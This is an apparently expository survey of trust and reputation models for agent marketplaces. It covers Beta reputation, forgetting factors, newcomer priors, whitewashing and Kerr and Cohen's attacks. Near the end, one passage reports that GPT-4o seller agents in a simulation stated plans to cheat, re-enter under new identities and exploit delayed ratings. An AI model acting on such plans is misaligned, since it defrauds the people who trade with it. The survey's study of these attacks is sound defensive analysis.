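Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take the answer from probability theory. Let p be the unknown probability that a delivery from the Seller is good, and assume that p stays the same from one delivery to the next. Before the first delivery, the Buyer treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A particular sequence of r good and s bad deliveries has probability pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the Buyer's new distribution over p is proportional to that expression, which makes it a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The mean of this distribution is the probability that the next delivery will be good:

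trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The update rule is simple. The Buyer adds 1 to r after a good delivery and 1 to s after a bad one.

The added 1 and 2 in the formula work like two imaginary deliveries, one good and one bad. They give a Seller with no record a trust of 0.5, though a designer may have reasons to choose another starting value. As real deliveries accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less. If 8 of 10 deliveries were good, trust is 9/12 = 0.75, while 80 of 100 gives 81/102, or about 0.79, which is closer to the actual share of 0.8.

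These two values are close, but the longer record leaves much less uncertainty about p. The Beta distribution shows this because it gives a probability for every range of p. After 8 good and 2 bad deliveries, there is a 95% probability that p lies between 0.48 and 0.94. After 80 good and 20 bad, the range is 0.71 to 0.87. If the Buyer needs a Seller whose batches are good at least 70% of the time, the probability that the Seller falls short is 31% with the shorter record and about 1.5% with the longer one.

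Jøsang and Ismail also allow fractions and weights. If a delivery is 70% satisfactory, the Buyer can add 0.7 to r and 0.3 to s. If the order was large enough to get a weight of 5, the Buyer adds 3.5 to r and 1.5 to s instead. The weights stop a string of trivial sales from counting for more than one expensive failure.

The formula treats deliveries as independent. If one faulty production run caused both of a Seller's bad batches, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and the Buyer's count overstates the evidence.

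### How much evidence stands behind a value

Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010), condense the spread of the distribution into a single number, certainty:

certainty = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

Here f is the Buyer's probability density over p. With no evidence, f equals 1 everywhere and certainty is 0. Evidence raises f above 1 for some values of p and lowers it below 1 for others by the same total area, so the ½ avoids counting that shift twice. If the Buyer knew only that p was between 0.5 and 1, f would be 2 in that range and 0 outside it, and certainty would be 0.5. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 0.6 would raise certainty to 0.9.

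When f is the Beta distribution, the definition gives these values:

| Good | Bad | Trust | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Wang and Singh report 0.46 and 0.70 for the evenly split records of 10 and 100 deliveries, but integrating their definition gives 0.45 and 0.76, the values shown here.

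Wang and Singh prove that certainty rises with the amount of evidence if the ratio of good to bad outcomes stays fixed, because the curve becomes narrower and taller. They also prove that, for a fixed number of outcomes, certainty is lowest when good and bad are equal. For example, four good deliveries out of four make low values of p unlikely, while two out of four are compatible with a broad range of values around the middle, so the curve is flatter.

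New evidence can therefore lower certainty. Ten bad deliveries bring it to 0.72, and ten good ones after that reduce it to 0.56. An earlier measure by Jøsang depends only on the number of outcomes, so it gives 0.80 for any four deliveries, whatever the mix of good and bad.

High certainty means that the Buyer knows p well, but this doesn't always help it predict the next batch. After 50 good and 50 bad batches, the Buyer can be fairly sure that p is near 0.5, so it can only guess whether the next batch will be good.

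Wang and Singh use certainty to divide the Buyer's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After 8 good and 2 bad deliveries, the certainty is 0.52. They split it in proportion to the outcomes, which gives 0.42 belief and 0.10 disbelief, and the remaining 0.48 is uncertainty. An agent can convert these three numbers back into the original counts, which is useful when agents exchange reports.

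They tested the measure on the ratings of five Amazon sellers of a film soundtrack, using belief to predict each rating from the earlier ones. For all five sellers, belief had a lower average error than the running average of the seller's ratings. The reduction ranged from about 10% (0.135 to 0.122) to about 20% (0.233 to 0.186). The test was narrow, however, because it covered only five sellers of one product, all highly rated.

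Certainty in this sense does not account for time, so a long, consistent record scores highly even if it is years old. In *Confidence as a Means to Assess the Accuracy of Trust Values* (2012), Kiefhaber, Anders and colleagues at Augsburg University give three reasons to doubt a trust value: the agent has had too few experiences with the partner, the experiences are too old, or they vary too much. They score each criterion from 0 to 1 and call the weighted average "confidence", which corresponds to certainty here.

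- Number: the score follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 1 at a chosen number of experiences, for which they suggest 25. For n experiences, it is 4(n/25)³ up to the halfway point and 1 − 4((25 − n)/25)³ after it.
- Age: each experience counts as 1 if it is recent and 0 if it is older than a cutoff, with a smooth decline in between. The score is the average.
- Variance: the score falls from 1, when all experiences are the same, to 0, when their variance is 0.25, the highest possible for outcomes between 0 and 1.

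A recent record of 8 good and 2 bad deliveries scores 0.26 for number, 1 for age and 0.19 for variance, which average 0.48 with equal weights. With 80 good and 20 bad, the number score rises to 1 and the average to 0.73. The variance score stays at 0.19 however many deliveries are added at the same ratio, because Kiefhaber and colleagues treat erratic behaviour as a reason for doubt in itself. In Wang and Singh's measure, enough evidence overcomes the conflict between good and bad outcomes.

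Kiefhaber and colleagues illustrate the age criterion with a simulated partner whose average quality fell from about 0.6 to 0.2 at the start of a 30-step period without dealings. The other agent's trust value could not reflect the change, but its age score dropped, indicating that the value might be out of date. When dealings resumed, the variance score fell too, because the record now included both the old behaviour and the new.

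### When behaviour changes

A low score warns the Buyer about an old record but doesn't correct it. Jøsang and Ismail correct it by letting old outcomes fade. Before adding each new outcome, the Buyer multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

new r = λ × old r + (1 if the delivery was good, otherwise 0)

new s = λ × old s + (1 if the delivery was bad, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9, the latest delivery counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The total stays below 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 outcomes, so trust in a Seller that never fails approaches at most (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.92. If 80% of a Seller's batches are good, the faded counts fluctuate around 8 good and 2 bad, and the Buyer's trust around 0.75, even after thousands of deliveries.

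The exponential moving average is a simpler method that stores only the trust value:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a good delivery and 0 for a bad one. Once the faded counts reach their cap of 1 / (1 − λ), the share of good outcomes, r / (r + s), follows exactly this rule.

The moving average and the Beta value differ at the start of a relationship and at the extremes. With λ = 0.9 and a starting trust of 0.5, one good delivery raises the moving average to 0.55 but the Beta value to 0.67, because the first delivery makes up much of a short record. After a long run of good deliveries, the moving average approaches 1, while the Beta value levels off at 0.92. The moving average also doesn't record the number of outcomes, so the Buyer can't tell whether a trust of 0.8 is based on five deliveries or five hundred.

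In both methods, a lower λ makes the Buyer react faster to real changes and to bad luck. The next table shows the Beta value after 50 good deliveries, and after one or five bad ones follow.

| Forgetting factor | After 50 good | Then 1 bad | Then 5 bad in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A Buyer with λ = 0.5 reacts almost immediately if the Seller switches to a worse factory, whereas a Buyer that never forgets still trusts the Seller at 0.89 after five failures in a row. But the Buyer with λ = 0.5 also cuts its trust to 0.50 after a single failure, even if a courier dropped the box and the Seller is as good as ever.

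ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out when forgetting improves predictions. They modelled a partner that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own success rate, and derived a formula for the expected squared error of the Beta value. Their main example had four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

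When the partner had less than a 50% chance of staying in the same state from one interaction to the next, the best factor was close to 1, which means almost no forgetting. The partner changed so often that its long-run average predicted the next outcome better than its latest outcomes did. Some forgetting helped with more stable partners, but the best factor was again close to 1 for a partner that never changed. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when behaviour changes rarely.

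Even then, choosing λ is difficult. When the chance of staying in the same state was above 90%, the error depended heavily on the exact value of λ. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a rule of thumb, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of interactions over which behaviour is likely to stay the same. For m = 10, this gives 0.9, but they give no method for estimating m. Forgetting also lets a dishonest Seller offset a bad delivery with a few good ones, so the best λ for an honest but changeable partner may be a poor defence against a calculating one.

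### From a trust value to a decision

The Buyer can derive a threshold from the stakes. If a good batch brings a gain G and a bad one a loss L, buying pays on average when

T > L / (G + L)

In the earlier example, a good batch was worth 10, while a bad one cost 100 on Seller 1's terms and 5 on Seller 2's. The thresholds are therefore 0.91 and 0.33.

A designer has to choose the threshold and the forgetting factor together. With λ = 0.9, a new Seller needs 22 good deliveries in a row for its trust to pass 0.91, and one bad delivery then drops it back below the threshold. With λ = 0.8, trust can never exceed 6/7 (about 0.86), so the Buyer would refuse Seller 1's terms from any Seller, however good its record.

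When several Sellers pass, the Buyer can pick the one it trusts most, but doing this every time can leave it stuck with a worse Seller. Suppose 90% of Seller 1's batches are good, but its first delivery is bad, which puts the Buyer's trust in it at 0.33. Only 60% of Seller 2's batches are good, and the Buyer's trust in it settles near 0.6. The Buyer keeps choosing Seller 2 and never collects the evidence that would correct its view of Seller 1. To avoid this, it has to explore by occasionally buying from a Seller that doesn't currently look best.

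Kiefhaber and colleagues simulated one way to do this. At each of 8,000 steps, an agent chose one of 100 partners at random, with probability proportional to its trust in them. It therefore chose good partners more often but still sometimes chose poor ones. By the end, the agent was earning about 9.6% more than one that chose purely at random. Weighting the choice by trust times confidence gave no significant further improvement. A two-stage method, which drew ten candidates by trust and then picked one by trust times confidence, earned 17.8% more than random choice.

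Kiefhaber and colleagues take this as evidence that confidence is valuable when combined with a good selection method. But they did not test a two-stage method that used trust alone, so the gain may come from selecting twice. Average payoffs were about 0.9 for 30 partners, 0.6 for 40, 0.45 for 20 and 0.25 for 10. If trust matched these payoffs exactly, choosing partners with probability proportional to trust would beat random choice by about 11%. Choosing them with probability proportional to trust squared, which is roughly what two rounds of selection produce, would beat it by about 20% without using confidence.

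By the same figures, an agent that dealt only with the top 30 partners would earn 44% more than one that chose partners at random, so this much exploration gives up a lot of potential earnings. Multiplying by confidence also discourages exploration, because it favours partners the agent already knows well.

Trust can also guide a decision that comes after the agreement, namely how often to check on the partner. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Mark Burgess treats checking as work that trust saves. Once an agent has decided to engage with a partner, it checks at the rate

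v = √(2 × (V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

V_S is the receiver's estimate of the sender's potential to keep its promise, and V_R is the receiver's measure of the effort it puts into accepting what the sender delivers. The risk term is the part of the gap the receiver chooses to leave unchecked, and ρ sets how much effort each level of checking takes. If V_S is higher than V_R, the receiver doesn't need to check.

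For example, let V_R be 1 and ρ be 0.02, and suppose that the Buyer accepts no risk. It then makes four checks a month on a Seller with V_S = 0.84 and eight on a Seller with V_S = 0.36. The second Seller's shortfall is four times as large, but the Buyer only doubles its checks. If the Buyer accepts a risk of 0.07 with the first Seller, it can make three checks a month instead of four.

The square root comes from an analogy with kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, not from data on the resources that checking uses. Burgess notes that the resources needed differ between agents. A program in a data centre can do far more checking than a battery-powered vehicle can.

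Fewer checks also mean slower learning. If the Buyer inspects one delivery in five, it needs fifty deliveries to record ten outcomes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, old evidence then fades five times more slowly per delivery than if the Buyer inspected everything. A trusted Seller that lowers its quality can therefore ship many bad batches before the Buyer's trust in it falls.

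## Setting the first value for an unknown agent

A Seller that joined the market this morning has no deliveries for the Buyer to count, so the Buyer needs a prior. Two numbers define it: a starting value a, and a weight W, which is the number of imaginary deliveries behind that value. After r good and s bad deliveries,

trust = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

The Beta formula is the case where a = 0.5 and W = 2, a neutral prior. A more cautious Buyer might set a at 0.2, which protects it from bad newcomers but can shut out good ones. On Seller 2's terms, where a good batch is worth 10 and a bad one costs 5, the Buyer needs trust above 0.33. A newcomer offering the same terms would start at 0.2 and never get the order that could raise the Buyer's trust in it. The newcomer could solve this by taking more than 2 off the price, which raises the gain above 12, cuts the loss below 3 and brings the threshold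 below 0.2. A smaller order wouldn't help, because it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion and leaves the threshold unchanged.

The Buyer could also start newcomers at the average success rate of its past partners. If those Sellers delivered good batches 70% of the time, 0.7 is a fair guess for another Seller from the same population. But the Buyer picked its partners because they looked good, while the newcomers may include Sellers that have lost their customers elsewhere. The average result of past newcomers' first deliveries is a better guide, and it falls if newcomers get worse.

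### Stereotypes

Newcomers differ in ways the Buyer can see before any deal, such as who owns them, what they sell and which trade bodies they belong to. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) describes how an agent can turn such features into stereotypes. The agent fits a regression model to the features and behaviour of its past partners, then uses it to predict a newcomer's trustworthiness from the newcomer's features. This prediction becomes the starting value.

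Suppose the Buyer's records show that Sellers with a factory quality certificate average 0.85 and those without one average 0.35. A newcomer with a certificate then starts 0.5 above a newcomer without one. If their deliveries turn out equally well and W = 2, the gap shrinks to 0.25 after two deliveries each, 0.08 after ten and 0.02 after fifty. A wrong stereotype therefore does little lasting damage if the Buyer deals with the newcomer at all.

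Burnett and colleagues show that stereotypes can complement existing trust models and increase confidence in their evaluations when direct experience and other agents' reports are scarce. Agents can also share stereotypes, so a new Buyer can use one that another agent has formed. In a new market, though, no agent has the experience to form one. Stereotypes can also help expose bias in reports, for example when a Witness underrates every Seller from one region.

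A learned rule can fail when Sellers fake the features it relies on. Suppose the Buyer reads about the quality certificate in a Seller's profile and can't check it. Sellers whose batches are good only 20% of the time can copy the claim and start at 0.85. Once the records contain as many impostors as genuine holders, the prediction falls to about 0.53, even for honest newcomers with a real certificate.

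A starting value can also be based on too few members of a group. If the Buyer has dealt with only two Sellers from a certain port, and they average 0.2, every other Seller from that port starts at 0.2, including one whose batches are good 90% of the time. Unless the Buyer explores, it then avoids the port and the error persists. A designer can reduce this error by moving the averages of small groups towards the overall average. If the overall average is 0.7 and is given the weight of five Sellers, the port's starting value becomes (2 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.7) / 7 = 0.56.

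### References that the newcomer carries

A Seller that is new to the Buyer may have a long history with other customers. FIRE, the model in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006), lets the Seller present evidence of that history through *certified reputation*, one of the model's several sources of trust. After each deal, a provider asks its customer for a signed rating. It stores these ratings and shows some of them to prospective customers, like a job applicant supplying references.

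The signature stops the provider from altering a rating, but the provider can still leave out bad ratings. Huynh expects a rational provider to show only its best ratings, which biases references upwards. For example, a Seller whose batches are good only 30% of the time has a 76% chance of collecting at least five good ratings in twenty deliveries. If it shows only five good ratings, the Buyer can't distinguish it from a Seller that has made five deliveries without a failure.

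References still give some indication of what a provider can achieve, and the Buyer can get them without searching for witnesses. Huynh tested the use of references in a simulation with 100 providers and 500 consumers. The table shows the average utility that two groups of consumers gained from their first purchases. Both groups used direct experience and witness reports, but only one also used references.

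| Purchase | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2nd | −0.39 | 2.08 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 10th | 2.57 | 5.89 |

The experiment favored references because all agents reported honestly. Honest ratings in the simulation also varied by at most 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which limited how much a provider could gain by choosing its best ratings. In a market where the same Seller ships both excellent and useless batches, selected references would be far more misleading.

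When Huynh added referees that inflated their ratings of friendly providers, consumers generally earned less as the share of such referees grew. FIRE compares references with what the provider then delivers, and gives less weight to referees that prove inaccurate. The consumer therefore also needs a starting credibility for an unknown referee. At 0, the consumer ignores the referee until outcomes confirm its ratings, and at 1, it believes the referee fully until outcomes contradict them. Huynh used 0.5 in the experiments, slightly less than a referee with a record of accuracy would typically get.

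A provider that has never made a sale has no references. Huynh suggests that it join an organisation that vouches for its members, such as a manufacturer's network of authorised dealers. Consumers could then apply a rule that gives authorised dealers a certain level of trust.

### The Ottawa trust certificate

*Bootstrapping Trust Evaluation Using a Trust Certificate Model*, Almoaber's 2015 thesis at the University of Ottawa, combines endorsements and references in one document, a trust certificate. The certificate contains the provider's identity, public key, roles and past ratings. The organisation that grants a role signs it and sets an expiry date, and customers sign their ratings.

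The consumer assigns each role a value v from −1 to 1 and a degree of belief b from 0 to 1. It then computes

role-based trust = (sum of b × v / sum of b) × (number of roles / maximum number)

In Almoaber's example, one provider has two roles, with values of 0.4 and 0.5 and beliefs of 0.2 and 0.3. Their weighted average is 0.46. A second provider has the same two roles plus a third with value 0.2 and belief 0.1, which lowers its average to 0.42. Almoaber considers it undesirable that the provider with more roles scores lower. With a maximum of five roles, the second factor changes the scores to 0.18 and 0.25. But this also rewards providers for adding minor roles, while a provider with a single role that the consumer values at 0.9 gets only 0.18.

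The formula for ratings works the same way, except that it weights each rating by recency instead of belief. In the simulation, a rating's weight halves every 100 time steps. Almoaber argues that this pushes providers to show their recent ratings. But the formula divides by the sum of the weights, so ageing all the ratings equally doesn't change the average. Five ratings of 0.8 that are all 100 steps old still average 0.8. A provider can therefore hide its latest failures without penalty.

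Almoaber presents help for providers with no history as an advance on FIRE, although Huynh's authorised-dealer rule already covers that case. The certificate does add a standard format and an identity check. In a simulation where half the providers were good, consumers using certificates chose a good provider every time, while consumers choosing at random did so about 60% of the time. This is weak evidence because Almoaber assumed that agents exchange information honestly, gave bad providers' certificates only negative ratings, and tested no alternative except random choice.

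Almoaber notes that a bad provider has a reason to hide its ratings, because consumers are much more likely to choose an agent with no history than one with a bad record.

### Whitewashing

An agent can also escape a bad record by registering under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Suppose a Seller has made two good deliveries and six bad ones, so the Buyer's trust in it is 3/10 = 0.3. If newcomers start at 0.5, re-registering raises the Seller's trust by 0.2. The table shows how many good deliveries in a row it would then need to reach a higher level of trust.

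| Name and prior | Starting trust | To reach 0.5 | To reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old name | 0.3 | 4 | 25 |
| New name, a = 0.5, W = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| New name, a = 0.2, W = 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| New name, a = 0.3, W = 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 25 |

Lowering the starting value to 0.2 does not solve the problem, because new evidence quickly overrides a prior with so little weight. After one good delivery, the Seller would have a trust of 0.47 under its new name and 0.36 under the old one. The prior in the last row removes the advantage of a new name by treating every newcomer as if it already had this Seller's record. An honest newcomer then needs 25 good deliveries to reach 0.8, compared with three under the neutral prior.

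### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that free name changes make some such burden on newcomers unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Players can see everything done under a name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

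If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. If names are free, a player can defect, change its name and return as a newcomer with whom others cooperate. The players could threaten to defect against everyone forever after a single defection, but one mistake or one malicious player would then end all cooperation.

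Friedman and Resnick propose a "paying your dues" strategy instead. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q. This probability has to be high enough to make a good name worth keeping. Leaving aside mistakes and assuming a large population, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 1 in the current round.
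2. With probability 1 − α, the player is still there in the next round and has to return as a newcomer.
3. If dues apply in that round, it loses 2 when it meets a veteran, because it gets −1 instead of 1. It loses 1 when it meets another newcomer, because it gets 1 instead of the 2 that a veteran would have taken.
4. A share α of the players are newcomers, so the expected loss is (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α]. Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

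Each time a veteran takes dues, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. In any round, a player has a probability of α(1 − α) of being a veteran who meets a newcomer, so the average payoff per round is

1 − α(1 − α)q = 1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of the players leave each round, veterans take dues from newcomers 58% of the time and the average payoff is 0.95. If 25% leave, these figures are 76% and 0.86. Dues therefore reduce the average payoff only slightly in a stable community, but substantially where agents come and go quickly.

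Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than charging newcomers dues. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to deter veterans from defecting and then changing their names. Dues create this difference with the least waste, because the veteran gains half of what the newcomer loses. Charging dues only after a round in which someone defected would spare newcomers little, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

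By the same argument, starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient than having them transfer value to veterans. For the Buyer, this favours getting a discount from a newcomer over placing a smaller first order. Friedman and Resnick point out that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for their cheques to clear before the seller ships the goods.

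In their model, reputation is only a motive to behave well, because every player is equally able to cooperate. In the sensor market, some newcomers can't make good sensors, so caution also helps the Buyer find out which ones can.

### Entry fees and permanent names

A fee for each new name could replace dues. If the operator shares the money among existing players, a player who stays for an average time gets its fee back, but one who leaves early does not. The payments also give players a reason to stay after they have lost interest. If the operator keeps the money, the fee may exclude poorer players. A slow registration process is a similar deterrent, but it wastes everyone's time.

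Friedman and Resnick show how an entry fee can exclude poor players, using an example in which each player has a 10% chance of leaving per round. A unit of money is worth one unit of game payoff to a poor player but only a hundredth of a unit to a wealthy one. A player who defects gains 1 and has a 0.9 chance of staying long enough to need a new name, so the fee must be at least 1 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to deter wealthy players from defecting. A poor player would not join at that fee because it expects to earn at most 10 before leaving.

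Friedman and Resnick prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one identifier per "arena", such as a particular marketplace. People can still take part under ordinary names, but others defect against them. Anyone who uses the permanent identifier therefore commits to keeping their record, and newcomers who use it no longer have to accept poor treatment at first.

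A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary sign the applicant's new identifier without being able to read it. The applicant disguises the identifier before sending it and removes the disguise after the intermediary signs it, and the signature remains valid. The intermediary knows that the applicant has an identifier but not which one.

This replaces an honest newcomer's dues with other burdens. The newcomer has to prove its true identity to the intermediary, and it may have to wait before using its identifier, because the intermediary could otherwise link the new name to the latest applicant. It also can't get another permanent identifier if it loses its key or makes a bad early mistake. Ford and Strauss (2008) propose "pseudonym parties", events that newcomers must attend in person to receive a virtual identity, limited to one per person.

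The size of the arena an identifier covers affects both accountability and privacy. If one identifier covers every online auction, a cheat can't escape its record by moving to another site. But in Friedman and Resnick's example, an honest seller of both children's toys and sex toys also can't keep the two businesses separate.

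## Agents that earn trust and then abuse it

The Beta rule predicts a Seller's next delivery by assuming that every delivery has the same chance of being good. A Seller that knows the rule can time its bad deliveries so that trust in it never falls far enough to lose a customer.

Suppose the Buyer uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 and requires trust of at least 0.7. A long clean record gives the Seller the highest trust it can reach, 11/12 or about 0.92. If the Seller then takes payment for three orders and ships junk each time, trust falls to 0.83, 0.76 and 0.69. The Buyer stops ordering only after the third fraud.

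To cheat indefinitely, the Seller has to spread out its frauds. If a share f of its deals are frauds, trust in it averages (11 − 10f)/12, which equals 0.7 when f is 0.26. It can therefore cheat in about a quarter of its deals if the Buyer overlooks brief dips below 0.7. If the Buyer refuses to deal as soon as trust drops below 0.7, the Seller has to cheat slightly less often. With one fraud in every four deals, trust drops to 0.67 after each fraud, but with one in five it stays between 0.71 and 0.78.

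An honest Seller with the same 20% failure rate does worse. Its batches fail at random, so some failures fall close together, and its trust is below 0.7 about a quarter of the time.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analyse a con-man agent that behaves well until its trust reaches a chosen level, cheats once and then rebuilds. Against the Beta rule without forgetting, it needs level / (1 − level) good deals per fraud, which is 2.33 for a level of 0.7, 4 for 0.8 and 19 for 0.95. This number stays the same after each fraud, so the con-man can continue forever. They prove that it can also indefinitely exploit Regret, the direct-experience part of FIRE, and a model by Yu and Singh. It doesn't need to know the model's settings to exploit the Beta rule or Regret.

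In *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, Hazard and Singh distinguish between signalling and sanctioning. Signalling helps Buyers tell good Sellers from bad ones, while sanctioning gives Sellers a reason to behave well by threatening them with a lower trust score. If every Buyer requires a score of only 0.7, a fall from 0.92 to 0.83 does not sanction a Seller, because the Seller still meets every Buyer's requirement.

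### Ways to exploit a good record

A Seller can build a good record on cheap deals and then cheat on expensive ones. Suppose it delivers nine orders worth 10 each, cheats on a tenth worth 1,000, and repeats the pattern. If every outcome counts equally, trust in it never falls below 0.79, although 92% of its customers' money goes to fraudulent orders.

A Seller can also exploit the delay before Buyers discover a bad outcome. If Buyers learn the outcome after 14 days and the Seller takes five orders a day, it can cheat 70 times before the first fraud enters any record. A Seller about to leave the market has no reason to care what happens after that. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left.

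An agent can repeatedly earn and abuse trust by alternating between good and bad periods, because old evidence counts for less over time. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, ten frauds in a row cut trust from 0.92 to 0.37, but nine good deliveries raise it to 0.71. The Seller can make those deliveries on terms that require less trust, such as payment after inspection.

Finally, a Seller can treat some partners well and others badly. Suppose it serves nine Buyers honestly and always cheats the tenth. If each Buyer keeps its own record, the tenth soon stops buying. If they pool their records and buy equally often, all ten see an average trust of about 0.83, so the tenth keeps buying.

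Language-model agents make some of these plans without being told to. Lei and colleagues ran a simulated market with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers, and asked the sellers about their intentions before they acted. All of them planned to exploit their exit from the market, 63% planned to return under a new identity, 23% planned to cheat on more valuable deals and 16% planned to exploit delayed ratings. These figures measure stated intentions, and the questions may have suggested some of the plans.

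### Kerr and Cohen's attacks on five models

Designers often test trust models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, instead built sellers that planned their frauds, and tested them against five models:

- Tran and Cohen's model, in which buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- The Beta Reputation System, which adds other buyers' reports to a buyer's own counts.
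- TRAVOS, which asks for reports only when a buyer's own experience is insufficient, and discounts them by the reporter's past accuracy.
- Yu and Singh's model, which represents missing evidence explicitly and also turns to others when direct experience is insufficient.
- Basic Trunits, the authors' own system, in which sellers need enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale. The operator holds the units until the buyer gives feedback. The seller gains units if it was honest and loses those it put up if it cheated.

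Each simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers, with equal numbers of honest sellers, random cheats and planners. Buyers discovered a fraud after 14 days and always reported honestly. An honest sale earned 25% of the price, while a fraudulent sale earned all of it, so a seller that always cheated could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales.

The planners used four attacks. In the proliferation attack, they offered the same products through many accounts at once. A planner with nine accounts wins 90% of the sales against one equally rated rival, without cheating any buyer. In the delay attack, they sold honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. In the re-entry attack, a form of whitewashing, they cheated from the start and kept replacing their accounts. In the value attack, they were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. The table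 shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means the attack was more profitable than honest selling. The last column combines the delay, re-entry and value attacks. Kerr and Cohen left proliferation out of the combination because it was so successful on its own that including it would have made the results meaningless.

| Model | Random cheating | Proliferation | Delay | Re-entry | Value | Combined |
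|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 332 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 307 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 318 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 492 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 521 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 578 |

Every model except Tran and Cohen's made random cheating unprofitable, but none withstood proliferation, re-entry or the combined attack. The planners didn't need to know which model they were attacking. In the combined attack, they ran each tactic through a separate account. The accounts whose tactics succeeded made the money, and the others were idle.

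Beta and TRAVOS resisted the delay attack because buyers had found trustworthy sellers before the cheats returned under new names. TRAVOS did much worse than Beta against the value attack. Kerr and Cohen suggest that TRAVOS buyers with enough experience of a seller ignored warnings from others. Basic Trunits handled the value attack well, but the re-entry attack exploited the free starting balance it gave every new account. Basic Trunits also lets a steady honest seller accumulate more units than it needs, and the seller can then use the excess to commit fraud without losing business.

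The test was harsh in some ways, since two thirds of the sellers cheated and new accounts were free. But it was easier in other ways, since Kerr and Cohen gave buyers complete and honest reports and did not tune the attack settings. They show one run per case, though they say that results varied little between runs.

### Repairs and their cost to honest Sellers

The Beta rule can counter the value attack by giving large orders more weight. If each 10 of value counts as one outcome, nine good orders worth 10 each and one fraud worth 1,000 give a trust of 10/111, or 0.09, without forgetting. This weighting also penalizes a Seller that fails on a large order by accident. After 90 good orders worth 10 each, a single failure worth 1,000 cuts its trust from 0.99 to 0.47.

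Another fix is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a testbed for agents that both cooperate and compete, lowers trust three times as fast as it raises it. If each bad delivery counts three times in the Beta example, a Seller can cheat only once in 25 deals, instead of once in five, and still stay above 0.7. But an honest Seller with a 10% chance of failure per batch would be below 0.7 about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% when good and bad outcomes count equally.

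Asymmetric loss increases the number of good deals the Seller needs to recover from a fraud, but that number stays the same however often the Seller cheats. In Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, it rises after every fraud, because AER then shrinks the gain for good deals and increases the loss for bad ones. With a starting gain of 0.1, a starting loss of 0.2 and an adjustment rate of 0.1, the Seller needs 4 good deals to recover from its first fraud, 8 after the second, 15 after the third and 30 after the fourth. Salehi-Abari and White prove that this number keeps rising, so the Seller can't repeat a fixed cycle of good deals and fraud forever.

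However, AER doesn't distinguish accidents from fraud, and its gain and loss never return to their starting values. At the same settings, a Seller needs 66 good deliveries to recover from its fifth failure. An honest Seller that fails once in 50 deliveries would usually fail again before recovering.

Change detection looks for a sudden drop in quality. Suppose the Buyer raises an alarm whenever at least two of the last five deliveries were bad. This catches a trusted Seller that starts cheating on every order, but only after the outcomes arrive, so it doesn't remove the delay. It never catches a Seller that cheats only on every fifth order, yet an honest Seller with a 10% failure rate would set off the alarm after about 8% of its deliveries.

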